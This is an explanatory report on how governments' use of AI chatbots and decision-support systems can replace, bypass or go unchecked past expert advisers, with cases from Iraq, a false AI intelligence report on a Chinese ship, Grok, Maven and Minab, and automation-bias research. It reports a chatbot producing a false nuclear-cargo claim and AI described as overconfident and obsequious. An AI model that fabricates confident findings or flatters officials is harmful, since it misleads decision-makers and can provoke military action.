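# Human expert advice in government decisions as states rely more on AI, and the safeguards proposed for high-stakes policy

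## What do expert advisers do for a government, and how can AI displace them?

Governments base most of their important decisions on analysis by expert advisers, who do work such as reading intercepted messages or inspecting a reactor. An expert adviser is any specialist, inside or outside government, whose analysis informs a decision that someone else makes. Examples include intelligence analysts, diplomats, military planners, scientists and lawyers. In recent years governments have begun to give parts of this work to artificial intelligence (AI), especially large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Officials can use these systems to sort evidence, draft rules or estimate how another country will react, often within minutes. The worry is that specialists then lose their part in the decision, so that errors go unchallenged and nobody can explain afterwards why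 the government acted as it did. This worry is greatest in security policy, where secrecy keeps outsiders from checking the work and a mistaken judgment can help to start a war.

### One question, from the raw report to the president

The contribution of expert advisers is easiest to see in a case where much of the advice was wrong. In March 2001 US intelligence agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, and they obtained samples from a shipment on its way there. The tubes could serve as rotors in gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium for a bomb, or as the bodies of small artillery rockets. Their purpose mattered because the tubes became the main evidence for the claim that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme.

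Identifying the tubes' purpose from their alloy and measurements required knowledge of the machines that might use them. Analysts at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) concluded that the tubes were for centrifuges. Nuclear specialists at the Department of Energy thought them a poor fit for centrifuges and pointed out that their dimensions matched those of a rocket that Iraq already made. The US Army's conventional weapons analysts were also experts, and their opinion on rockets carried weight at the CIA, but they did not know that rocket's dimensions and advised that the tubes were poorly suited to rockets.

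Specialists also check where a claim comes from. In the same period, almost everything the agencies believed about Iraq's mobile biological weapons plants came from a single informant, codenamed Curveball, who had made it up. Some officials seriously doubted him before the war, but their doubts never reached Secretary of State Colin Powell, who was preparing to present the case to the United Nations. *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), now requires analysts across the US intelligence agencies to describe the quality of their sources, separate information from assumption, and assess plausible alternative explanations. It also defines "likely" as a probability of 55 to 80 per cent and "very likely" as 80 to 95 per cent. An organisation's rules for judging its own staff's work are its institutional standards.

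The next step is review by other offices. In October 2002 the agencies combined their views on Iraq in a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment for senior policymakers. Most of them endorsed the centrifuge theory. The Department of Energy and the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented, and the classified text recorded their dissent, so its readers could see that the government's own nuclear specialists disagreed. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) compared this text with the public version and found that the public version replaced the dissents with "most analysts assess" and omitted a box giving the level of confidence behind each key judgment. After the invasion the Iraq Survey Group, the team that searched the country for weapons, concluded that the tubes were for rockets.

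Other advisers turn an assessment into a list of options for the president, since the assessment itself does not include recommendations. The Belfer Center's *The U.S. National Security Council (NSC)* describes how this happens in the United States, through several levels of committees under the National Security Council. Officials of assistant-secretary rank work through the detail in policy coordination committees. The deputy heads of departments review that work, cabinet members settle the recommendations, and the president decides. In theory, this process carries options up to the president and decisions back down.

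Much of what the lower levels contribute is institutional knowledge. The staff are mostly career officials on loan from their departments for a year or two, and Curlee (2026) estimates in *The Purge* that they need 12 to 18 months to learn the job. They know, for example, how the Treasury must write a sanctions order for it to survive in court, or which ally will expect the first phone call. Curlee argues that when a department is absent from the discussions, its options are missing from the paper that reaches the president, so a military plan drawn up without diplomats will tend to lack a diplomatic way out. She was the council's acting senior director for intelligence programmes at the end of the Biden administration and in the first days of the next one, and the White House dismissed her in April 2025. She therefore has a stake in the subject, but her argument does not depend on her view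 of the people who dismissed her.

Advisers also put their name, or at least their office's name, to a judgment. ODNI requires analysts to explain how a major judgment differs from the one they published before, which makes sense only if someone is responsible for both. That responsibility also makes accountability possible. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a parliament or a court. The forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Investigators of the Iraq failure could interview the analysts, find out who had tested what, and establish which office had misread the tubes.

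### What the machines do

A large language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text that writes answers to written requests. It predicts which fragment of text is likely to follow the words so far, adds one, and repeats this until the answer is complete. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, conclude from this that such models always make things up, not just sometimes, and that the result sometimes happens to match reality.

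Language models often give correct answers because they are trained on a great deal of accurate writing and developers train them further to favour correct answers. Many deployed systems also fetch documents for the model to use. But the same process can produce true and false paragraphs in equally fluent prose, so fluency is no guide to whether a particular answer is right. Suppose an official in 2002 had asked such a system what Iraq's aluminium tubes were for. If its documents did not include the Energy Department's work on the Iraqi rocket, it could have produced a clear case that the tubes were for centrifuges, with no sign that evidence was missing. Human prose can mislead in the same way, but an analyst can at least tell a questioner whom she asked and what she could not find out. A model will also respond if asked how it reached its answer, but its response may not be a true account.

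Decision-support systems are a broader category of software that supplies analysis, options or recommendations while a human formally decides. Some contain a language model, while others are statistical tools that, for instance, estimate from past data where an attack is likely. Erskine and Miller distinguish them from automated defences, which can act without human approval. Decision-support systems are designed to have a human in the loop, meaning a person who must approve what the system proposes or can stop it.

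### Replacement, bypass and unchecked relay

AI can reduce the part that experts play in a decision by three different routes. The examples that follow are invented.

The first route is replacement, in which AI takes over the analysis and the adviser's post or task disappears. Suppose a foreign ministry employs four people to read a neighbouring country's newspapers and official statements. A language model starts producing their daily digest and does it well. The ministry moves three of the readers to other work and leaves the fourth post empty when its holder retires. Two years later, the neighbour's government revives an old phrase from a border dispute. The digest reports the phrase correctly, but nobody left at the ministry remembers what followed the last time the government used it.

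In a bypass, the advisers keep their posts, but the decision-maker asks an AI system instead of them. For example, a defence minister wants to know whether a rival state would take a naval exercise as a provocation. She asks the ministry's chatbot, reads that this is unlikely, and approves the exercise without consulting the desk officer who spent six years in the rival's capital.

In unchecked relay, the adviser stays in the chain but passes on AI output without independent judgment, which is harder to see from outside. For example, an analyst might have until noon to say whether a missile test signals a change of doctrine. He asks an AI system, finds the answer sensible, edits two sentences and sends it up under his own name. His superior believes she is reading a specialist's opinion. Researchers call the underlying habit automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite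 contrary evidence, or to stop looking for such evidence.

A government that guards against one of replacement, bypass and unchecked relay can remain exposed to the other two. Before it replaces analysts with an AI system, it needs to know whether the system's work meets the standards that theirs had to meet, and it needs a way to preserve their skills in case the answer changes. If Curlee is right about the 12 to 18 months, it cannot correct a mistake by rehiring in the middle of a crisis. Testing does not solve bypass, because even an excellent system lacks what a desk officer knows that is in no document. It helps to require that certain questions go to the responsible office and to record what the minister asked and what came back. This requirement does not prevent unchecked relay, because the responsible office did handle the question. Preventing that means changing how advisers work,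 for example by having them write down a view before they see the system's and giving them time to do so.

Of the three, bypass has the longest history among humans. AFSA, the professional association of American diplomats, counts the leader's informal circle of advisers, inside or outside government, as one of four pillars of national security policymaking, along with the formal committees and their expert staff. It warns that policy suffers when any pillar becomes too dominant or too weak. Curlee recalls that Vice President Dick Cheney and Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld often went around the committees before the Iraq war. A leader can add a chatbot to that informal circle and consult it at any hour, but a later inquiry cannot call it to testify as it could a friend of the president.

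Politicians can also reduce expert advice without using AI. According to Curlee, the National Security Council had 186 policy staff at the end of the Biden administration and fewer than 50 by June 2025, after successive dismissals related to political loyalty. Anyone who attributes a loss of expertise to AI has to rule out causes like this first.

### Delegating the analysis without delegating the decision

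A government can delegate a decision to AI, so that the machine's output takes effect without human approval, or it can delegate the analysis and keep the decision. Officials who defend the use of AI usually point out that a human still decides, which is often true. How much safer this is than delegating the decision depends on what the person who signs off is able to see.

A decision-maker chooses among the options in a briefing and weighs them by the probabilities it gives, so whoever compiles the briefing has already settled much of the decision. A reader of the public text on Iraq could have found "most analysts assess" accurate and still not known that the nuclear specialists were among those who disagreed. If an aide asks a language model to cut a forty-page assessment to one page, the model may well drop the dissents, because they are minority views that take several sentences to explain.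 The president would keep all her formal powers, and no one would have lied to her, but she would not know that the experts disagreed.

Erskine and Miller fear that even for nuclear weapons, where governments have been readiest to promise human control, leaders could remain formally in the loop while their role shrinks to endorsing outputs they can neither understand nor audit. The United States has 18 intelligence organisations, which are often protective of their own areas of responsibility. If each builds its own AI system, the president may receive several conflicting machine assessments and have little means of telling why they differ.

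There is also some evidence against displacement. *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) describes a workshop in which technology and regional experts worked through an imaginary Chinese blockade of Taiwan with a hypothetical AI assistant that proposed military options. The experts did not defer to it. They wanted to know how it worked and why it recommended what it did, and to compare its advice with that of the people around the table. They treated it as one more source of advice, and the discussion slowed down. Chivvis and Kavanagh expect that time pressure and too much faith in the system could instead lead a group to defer to it and sideline even its most experienced members. One participant likened having the AI in the meeting to having Henry Kissinger at the table. The evidence comes from a single workshop with a hypothetical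 system, and the participants were specialists who had time to ask questions.

### The case against the advisers

Human advisers can also make serious mistakes without AI. CIA officers wrongly concluded that Iraq's tubes were meant for centrifuges. Because they had already made up their minds, they turned down a suggestion that they obtain the specifications of the Italian rocket on which the Iraqi one was probably based. The commission that investigated the failure found no evidence of political pressure on analysts, the Arms Control Association reports, but it did find an environment that did not encourage doubt. The Energy Department had been right about the tubes and still supported the estimate's wider judgment that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. One of the department's analysts attributed that support to a reluctance to voice a different view at that moment.

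Advisers are also slow. Critics of the Biden administration's National Security Council found it cumbersome, as Curlee concedes, and two former defence secretaries accused Barack Obama's council of micromanaging the departments. Advisers also bring the interests of the agencies that employ them to committees, and those interests are a large part of why the committees exist.

AI might do better on some of these counts. Chivvis and Kavanagh suggest that a system could argue against the plan everyone in the room favours, or raise an option a tired group has overlooked. At a Harvard panel covered in the Harvard Gazette's *Worried about how AI may affect foreign policy?*, the government lecturer Ofrit Liviatan said that language models could speed up the drafting of laws and expose weaknesses in existing ones. Less human advice does not necessarily mean worse advice, since a minister may be better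 off with a decent answer tonight than with a cautious committee paper next month.

But replacing human advisers with AI does not remove all of their faults. Bruce Schneier, a computer security expert on the same panel, complained that current AI systems are overconfident and obsequious, and he expects attackers to hack any system that makes recommendations to a government. Departmental interests can also continue to influence advice. Chivvis and Kavanagh point out that the agency that builds and owns the system may gain influence in the debate, and the agencies with the most money will probably build the best systems.

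Human advisers also work under checks that governments created because advisers had failed. After the attacks of September 2001 and the Iraq estimate, Congress passed a law in 2004 that requires evaluation of intelligence analysts' work, including how well they express uncertainty, and the first version of the *Analytic Standards* turned that requirement into rules in 2007, according to the National Intelligence University, the intelligence agencies' own college. Analysts can also take complaints about bias or politicised reporting to an ombuds office. A government that replaces a fallible analyst with a model loses these checks too, unless it makes new arrangements for the model.

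## Where is AI already doing advisers' work?

Governments rarely announce that software has taken over part of an adviser's job. Most of what the public knows comes from journalists, whose sources in the security cases are usually anonymous officials. The best-documented cases are American and British. Some closely match replacement, bypass or unchecked relay, while others match only in part. The evidence ranges from a published government figure to the recollection of one person who was present.

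### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the American war with Iran, an intelligence report that an analyst had prepared with AI circulated in the US military. It falsely claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN revealed the incident on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), citing four anonymous sources who knew of it.

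According to the fullest retelling, Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, the analyst worked at Special Operations Command, the headquarters of the US military's special forces. The command's Pacific branch in Hawaii had supplied intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest, which the analyst entered into a chatbot. The chatbot combined it with public sources and classified intercepts from government databases, and misidentified the cargo as nuclear-weapons components. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

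The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* describes how commanders prepared to intercept a ship because of a report in which a chatbot had got the cargo wrong. The report looked like any other, and they treated it as accurate. Military aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were getting ready to board when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and found the error. They called the operation off, and the ship sailed on. One of CNN's sources called the report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war".

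An expert should have checked the chatbot's answer before it went into the finished report. Deciding whether an item on a manifest is part of a weapons programme takes someone who knows what such programmes buy, as it did with Iraq's aluminium tubes. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that such a person saw the identification before the report went out, and the analyst did not notice the mistake. The analyst therefore passed on the chatbot's answer unchecked, and readers had good reason to think it was the analyst's own judgment.

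The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. If the analyst had pasted the chatbot's answer into an email, somebody would probably have asked where it came from. The standard format made that question less likely, because military readers associate it with information an analyst has already weighed and sourced. A language model can produce the format in seconds without anyone doing that weighing or sourcing. Officials discovered the use of AI only when they reopened the intelligence, which suggests the report had not made it obvious.

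The check that did work came very late, when aircraft were already in the air, and the published accounts do not explain who ordered it or why. The story is more reassuring if the military always re-examines the intelligence before it boards a foreign ship, because then its procedures caught the error, than if one officer happened to feel uneasy and the United States was lucky.

CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying, or whether the analyst had used a commercial chatbot or one built for the government. The type of chatbot may matter less than it seems to. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* quotes a former senior official as saying that the government's own tools were mostly commercial products "wearing lipstick". The Pentagon and the Pacific command did not answer CNN's questions.

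Dozens of stories followed, but they repeat CNN's and add no independent evidence. Ynetnews attributes the account of aircraft and armed personnel to all four sources, while BOL News' *AI-generated false report puts Chinese ship in U.S. crosshairs* attributes it to two. One source said this was not an isolated case, but the accounts offer no second example that anyone could check. "Almost started a war" is one person's opinion of what would have followed a boarding, which might have led only to an angry diplomatic protest.

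The story is still credible, since four people described the same sequence and each step is ordinary. An overworked analyst asked a chatbot for help, then asked it to tidy up the result. Several veteran intelligence officials told CNN that AI adds to the pressure on analysts to publish quickly, and that younger analysts used to the tools may be more willing to trust them.

### A president and a prime minister ask a chatbot

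In December 2025 President Donald Trump spent hours questioning Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, during a private meeting with Musk in the Oval Office. TIME magazine reported this on 1 October 2026, citing one official who was present, and Bot Mutiny's *Trump Quizzed Grok on Maduro Capture Reaction, TIME Reports* (2026) summarises its account. Trump asked about his presidency and legacy, and about how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. Grok described Maduro as a repressive and deeply unpopular dictator whose fall many Venezuelans would probably celebrate.

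US forces seized Maduro on 3 January 2026, and people celebrated in the streets. Officials told TIME that Trump came away thinking Grok was ingenious.

The account comes from a single witness, and TIME carried no response from the White House, Musk or xAI. Some headlines went further than the account itself, in which Grok estimated how the Venezuelan public would react. La Gaceta's *Trump pidió consejo a Grok sobre la posible reacción venezolana* notes that TIME does not report that the chatbot recommended the capture. Two senior Democrats wrote to the White House asking it to preserve its chatbot records, but The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?*, which covers the letter, says no evidence has emerged that Grok's answer determined the operation. Trump was already ordering missile strikes on Venezuelan boats by December, so his policy was moving towards confrontation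 before he asked.

How Venezuelans would react to the capture of their president is a question for a regional specialist, like the one about a naval exercise that the invented defence minister put to her chatbot. TIME's witness described only one meeting, so the account does not show whether Trump bypassed such specialists. He may have asked the intelligence agencies the same question on another day, in which case Grok was one source among many. If he did not, he took his estimate of the reaction from a commercial product, with the man who sells it in the room.

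Grok's answer was correct as far as it went, but the question was easy because Maduro was widely known to be unpopular. A specialist would also have asked what the army would do and who would govern afterwards. The reported answer gave no indication that Venezuela's Supreme Court would make Delcy Rodríguez, Maduro's own vice-president, interim head of state. Officials say that Trump was deeply impressed, and he may consult Grok again, since leaders tend to return to advisers who impress them. But one good forecast on an easy question is weak evidence that the next one will be good.

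Other leaders also consult chatbots. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper *Dagens industri* in August 2025 that he often used ChatGPT and the French service Le Chat for a second opinion. His office said that he did not share sensitive information with them. The evidence is firmer than in Trump's case because Kristersson described his own use. But by his own account he used the chatbots in addition to his advisers, which suggests that he was not bypassing them.

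American officials came closer to bypassing expert advisers in 2025, when they used ChatGPT to help choose which humanities grants to cancel, although expert reviewers had already assessed those projects.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the day the United States and Israel launched their war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. Suspicion soon fell on AI because the US military had used it heavily to prepare its targets. Investigators and reporters have much firmer evidence about the outdated intelligence behind the strike than about AI's role in it.

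The school building had once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images show that walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base by 2017, and one from 2018 shows a football pitch and playground markings. These details come from NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, which retells a Bloomberg investigation that drew on more than two dozen current and former US officials. The US target database still listed the site as a military facility. A preliminary military investigation found that American forces had struck the school using this outdated data, according to Straight Arrow News' *Report finds targeting mistake led to US strike on Iran girls’ school*.

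An intelligence analyst noticed the change and flagged it in 2019, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which retells a *Los Angeles Times* investigation. The analyst used a digital tool that had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody corrected the entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

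The US military had the right information but lost it between two computer systems. Planners working by hand from the same database, without AI, could have made the same mistake. Some target data was already 10 or 20 years old during operations in Syria in the mid-2010s.

Palantir's Maven Smart System, an AI decision-support system, draws on more than 150 data inputs to help commanders choose targets and direct operations. Officials told Bloomberg that staff had entered the Minab site into Maven with its old classification, along with other potential targets, and that the site then appeared among the recommended targets for the first day. They also said that some people at Central Command, which ran the attack, had relied on Maven too much and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the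 data in the system or for spotting flawed intelligence, and that there was no evidence that its software had failed.

Other officials give a different account. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who blamed people, and it called the early speculation about AI wrong. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* relays a later CNN report that nearly reverses Bloomberg's account. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform had repeatedly displayed warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that staff had ignored them to save time. The Bloomberg and CNN accounts could both be true if they concern different systems or people, but they cannot both be the main explanation.

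News coverage often conflates two claims about the school in Minab. The first is that an AI system picked it out by its own error. The Decoder mentions earlier reports that Claude, Anthropic's language model, worked inside Maven and suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, but this does not show that a model misread anything about the school, which the database already listed as a military site. The second claim is that people checked less carefully because they trusted the system to check for them. Several officials have alleged this, and Bloomberg reports that the Pentagon's own investigators counted over-reliance on AI among the causes. If they are right, Minab was an instance of automation bias and comes close to unchecked relay.

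Outsiders cannot test the second claim because the Pentagon has not published its findings. An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been struck, yet there was still no final accounting more than 120 days later. In October, sources told reporters that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's advisers intended to withhold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Officials said the report had been nearly complete for months. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that a United Nations fact-finding mission has found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. That finding concerns the duty to verify a target, which is the same whether or not the military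 uses AI.

Civilian-harm specialists, whom the Pentagon used to employ, were almost entirely absent. According to Michigan Public (2026), they helped commanders confirm that a target was military, listed schools and religious sites that forces must not hit, warned of crowded areas and suggested smaller weapons. Officials told Bloomberg that no such specialist reviewed the Minab site. The rules did not require the review, but the officials thought it could have reduced the risk. The military also has an optional procedure for checking the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target, but it is unclear whether Central Command used it. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led the Pentagon programme from which Maven grew, said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

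Reported death tolls vary. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian harm in wars, counts at least 157 killed and 95 wounded at the school and a neighbouring pharmacy. In March, the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 dead. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 teachers killed, 182 in total, while Bloomberg reported more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. The figures differ partly because the sources count different things. Some figures are minimums that cover only deaths the source could confirm, some cover only children, and Airwars includes the pharmacy. The figures also date from different months, and some come from Iranian officials, whose government is a party to the war. The United States has not published its own count.

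### Drafting rules and sorting letters

Civilian departments have been more open about their use of AI, and most of their cases involve AI taking over tasks. The US Department of Transportation, which regulates the safety of aircraft, cars and pipelines, plans to draft rules with Gemini, Google's language model. Journalists reported the plan in January 2026, drawing on department records and interviews with six employees. According to the employees, a presenter told staff that Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the work of writing a regulation, with people doing the rest. The attraction is speed, since a new rule can take the department years.

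A regulation consists of a legal text and a long explanation of why the department chose it. Much of that explanation is routine, and a language model can probably write the routine parts well. But specialists also learn things by drafting a rule. An engineer who has to justify a braking distance in writing may notice that the tests covered only dry roads. If she instead reviews a fluent, finished draft, she has to think of wet roads unprompted. The department would keep its engineers and lawyers, so the model would take over one of their tasks rather than their jobs, but reviewers who are short of time might pass on its drafts unchecked.

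Some protection remains, because American departments normally have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and answer the important ones, and companies or campaigners can sue over the final rule. None of that applies to a classified intelligence report. The evidence here shows what the department's leaders plan to do, but little about how many rules Gemini will draft or how good they will be.

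When the British government consults the public on a policy, officials have to read the replies and report what people said, which can take months if there are tens of thousands of them. The government built an AI tool, Consult, to sort the replies into themes. It sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results.

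The 22 hours distinguish Consult from the ship incident, because someone decided in advance that experts would check the output and gave them time to do it. The task also suits this kind of check, since every reply stays on file and an expert can sort a batch by hand and compare the result with the machine's. A mistake at this stage does little harm, because officials can sort the replies again.

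The experts' check was limited. If 22 hours was the total, they had about a second and a half for each response, so they must have worked from themes and samples. That is a sensible way to find common errors but a poor way to find the one reply from a retired engineer who spotted a flaw everyone else missed, and consultations exist partly to catch such replies. Officials sorting by hand might have overlooked it too, especially after the first few thousand responses. The figures also come from the government that built the tool and wants departments to use it. Still, Consult is the clearest case so far in which AI took over a large part of a task while experts kept a defined role in it.

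The United Arab Emirates announced in April 2025 that AI would help write and revise its laws. This could extend the Transportation Department's idea to a whole legal system.

Foreign ministries have started more modestly. The US State Department gives its staff an internal chatbot, StateChat, to summarise, translate and draft documents. Some of this is secretarial work, but a summary can leave out dissent, as the public version of the Iraq estimate did, so a ministry can hand over part of an adviser's judgment without regarding it as advice. This kind of use is probably far more common than a president's questions to Grok. There is little public evidence on how often diplomats check such summaries against the originals.

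### Did AI push the experts out?

The United States has dismissed many of its advisers since January 2025, and over the same period it gave AI to many more of its officials. Judging by most of the available figures, the dismissals had causes other than replacement by AI.

The civilian-harm programme had about 200 people, some 30 of them at a dedicated centre, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*. Hegseth cut it by about 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people. The team at Central Command shrank from ten people to one, and the military restored only a handful of posts for the operations in Iran. The National Security Council lost most of its policy staff in the loyalty dismissals Curlee described. The State Department dismissed more than 1,300 employees in July 2025 in what it called a reorganisation.

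AI does not appear to have displaced the civilian-harm teams, because there is no sign that it was doing their work before or soon after they left. Nobody has described a system that took over their no-strike lists or their advice on smaller weapons, and officials who spoke to Bloomberg said the work was simply not done at Minab. Oona Hathaway, a professor of international law at Yale, attributed the cuts to priorities, saying that civilian protection had lost importance at every level. Displacement does not explain the National Security Council cuts either, because a purge over loyalty does not depend on whether a machine can do the job. The State Department was using StateChat around the time of its dismissals, but that does not show that one caused the other.

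There is more support for the idea that AI fills gaps governments had already created. Shanahan called targeting a moribund career field that had withered over two decades while the military focused on counterterrorism. He said that as early as 2017 he could barely find people for the work. Language models cannot have caused that shortage, but a command with too few targeting specialists has an obvious reason to rely on Maven. After the Minab strike, Palantir reportedly changed its software to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag errors that human reviewers may have missed. If commanders come to depend on that feature, software will do part of the verification that people had neglected, and it will be harder to argue for hiring people back. The Transportation Department had also lost several thousand employees by the time its plan for Gemini became public.

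In these cases officials have mostly cited speed as their reason for adopting AI, though a government could also tell its critics that AI is good enough for it to manage with fewer experts. Hegseth launched the Pentagon's AI strategy in January 2026 with a promise to remove bureaucratic barriers, and the strategy aims to give about three million military and civilian staff access to AI models. That figure is a target for access and doesn't show how many staff use AI for analysis, let alone how many have stopped asking a specialist.

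Speed may displace experts even where no one loses a job. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, and officials said Maven had cut hours of work to minutes. If Central Command had kept its ten-person civilian-harm team, each member would have had about a hundred first-day targets to review, which they could have managed over months of planning. But the administration's order for an overwhelming first assault left less time to settle the targets, and a review that takes a specialist half a day does not fit into a process that takes minutes. People made the political decision to strike quickly, and software let them carry it out on that scale without waiting for the specialists.

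Telling these explanations apart requires knowing when a machine took over a task, when the people who used to do it left, and who, if anyone, checked the work in between. Those dates are not public for most of the cases. Minab may be the first exception, because a provision in the House of Representatives' defence bill would require the Pentagon to give its final report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it.

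## Do officials still use their own judgment when AI answers first?

Human review of AI output protects a decision only if reviewers notice when the system is wrong and are willing to say so. They may fail to do this because they trust the system too much, accept any output that confirms their opinions, have lost the skill to spot errors, or don't want to contradict it in front of colleagues. Researchers have measured over-trust fairly well but have hardly measured group pressure, and few of their subjects were serving officials.

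An invented example shows how much depends on the reviewer. Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 reports a year for a ministry, and 50 of them are wrong. If reviewers judge each report independently and catch 90 per cent of the errors, 5 wrong reports reach the minister. If they come to defer to the system and catch only 50 per cent, 25 get through, even though the system makes no more errors than before and a person still approves every report.

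A more accurate system may not make up for reviewers paying less attention. If the ministry buys one that gets only 20 reports wrong, deferential reviewers will let 10 through, twice as many as independent reviewers let through from the worse system. A second deferential reviewer would halve the number again if their misses were unrelated to the first's, but a fluent mistake that convinces the first reviewer will often convince the second too.

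### Too much trust

Automation bias can lead people to follow wrong advice, which researchers call an error of commission. The analyst who passed on a chatbot's claim about the Chinese ship made this error. Automation bias can also lead people to miss a problem because the system raised no alarm, which is an error of omission. If the officials who complained of over-reliance on Maven before the Minab strike are right, staff made an error of omission by taking the lack of a warning as reassurance.

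*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) reviews research on aviation, medicine and the armed forces that traces the habit of deferring to automation to how people divide their attention. An analyst who has checked two hundred correct summaries has learned that checking is usually a waste of time. A system that is nearly always right can therefore be harder to supervise than an erratic one. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review of experiments in which people made more of these errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Language models add to the problem because the fluent explanation they attach to each answer makes the answer more believable.

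In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft in a picture was friendly or hostile. Participants then saw a recommendation, labeled as coming from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was right.

People who knew least about AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 25 per cent among people with a moderate background in AI and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this pattern to overconfidence, because people with a little knowledge think they understand the technology but do not yet know its limits. An official who has used a chatbot for a year but never studied one may well be among those most likely to change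 their answer. But these rates include people who changed a wrong answer to a right one. The participants were members of the public, and the "AI" was only a label on a message.

Kahn and colleagues later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against a picture guide, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials, including those where the advice was right, and the public group did so in 9.0 per cent. When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it about 8 per cent of the time and the public group about 18 per cent, according to the researchers' statistical model.

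The cadets also changed their answers more often when the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5 per cent of cases) than when they said testing was still under way (4.6 per cent). The public group barely distinguished between tested and untested advisers. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made little difference to the cadets. Military training may explain their better judgment, but the experiment cannot prove it, partly because the two surveys took place three years apart. The cadets were also student volunteers comparing the shapes of wings and tails, which is much easier than checking a claim about a foreign government's intentions.

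Doctors are a closer match for expert advisers, and researchers have studied them more. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue samples, showed automation bias in about 7 per cent of cases when they worked with AI suggestions. Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent, but it seemed to make them more severe. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings. In 12 of those 120 readings, or 10 per cent, the pathologist adopted the AI's error and did worse as a result.

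On these measures, nobody accepted close to half of the machine's errors, as the invented deferential reviewers do. But they were taking part in an experiment, and the picture in front of them usually contained the evidence they needed. A reviewer of a political forecast has no such picture. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) summarises earlier research suggesting that complex tasks and time pressure increase over-reliance, while having to answer to other people reduces it. Intelligence work is often both complex and urgent, so the ministry's reviewers could do considerably worse than the pathologists.

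### Too little trust

People also ignore machines that are right. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. The opposite happened in 2003, when American Patriot missile batteries were involved in two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn blame those accidents partly on an error in an automated decision aid and partly on an organisational habit of leaving the system on its automated settings.

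Researchers call the rejection of good machine advice algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public group did so in 45.1 per cent. They conclude that people discount good advice far more often than they accept bad advice. These figures probably exaggerate the problem. Kahn and colleagues counted anyone who did not switch to the AI's correct answer as rejecting it, and the number of trials suggests that they included people who had already given that answer.

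Reviewers in the invented ministry can also be too suspicious. Of the 1,000 reports, 950 are sound. If vigilant reviewers wrongly send back one in ten of those, 95 good reports arrive late or not at all. A reviewer could catch every error by rejecting every report, so to judge its reviewers, a ministry has to count both the sound reports they reject and the wrong ones they pass.

In some tasks, people should not intervene at all. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of US Navy F/A-18 pilots, who must keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch from a carrier. The flight computer sets the angle more reliably than even an elite pilot, and a manual correction makes a crash more likely. Kahn concludes that a human in the loop can create a false sense of security, and that militaries should design the whole system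 of people and machines around the errors each is likely to make.

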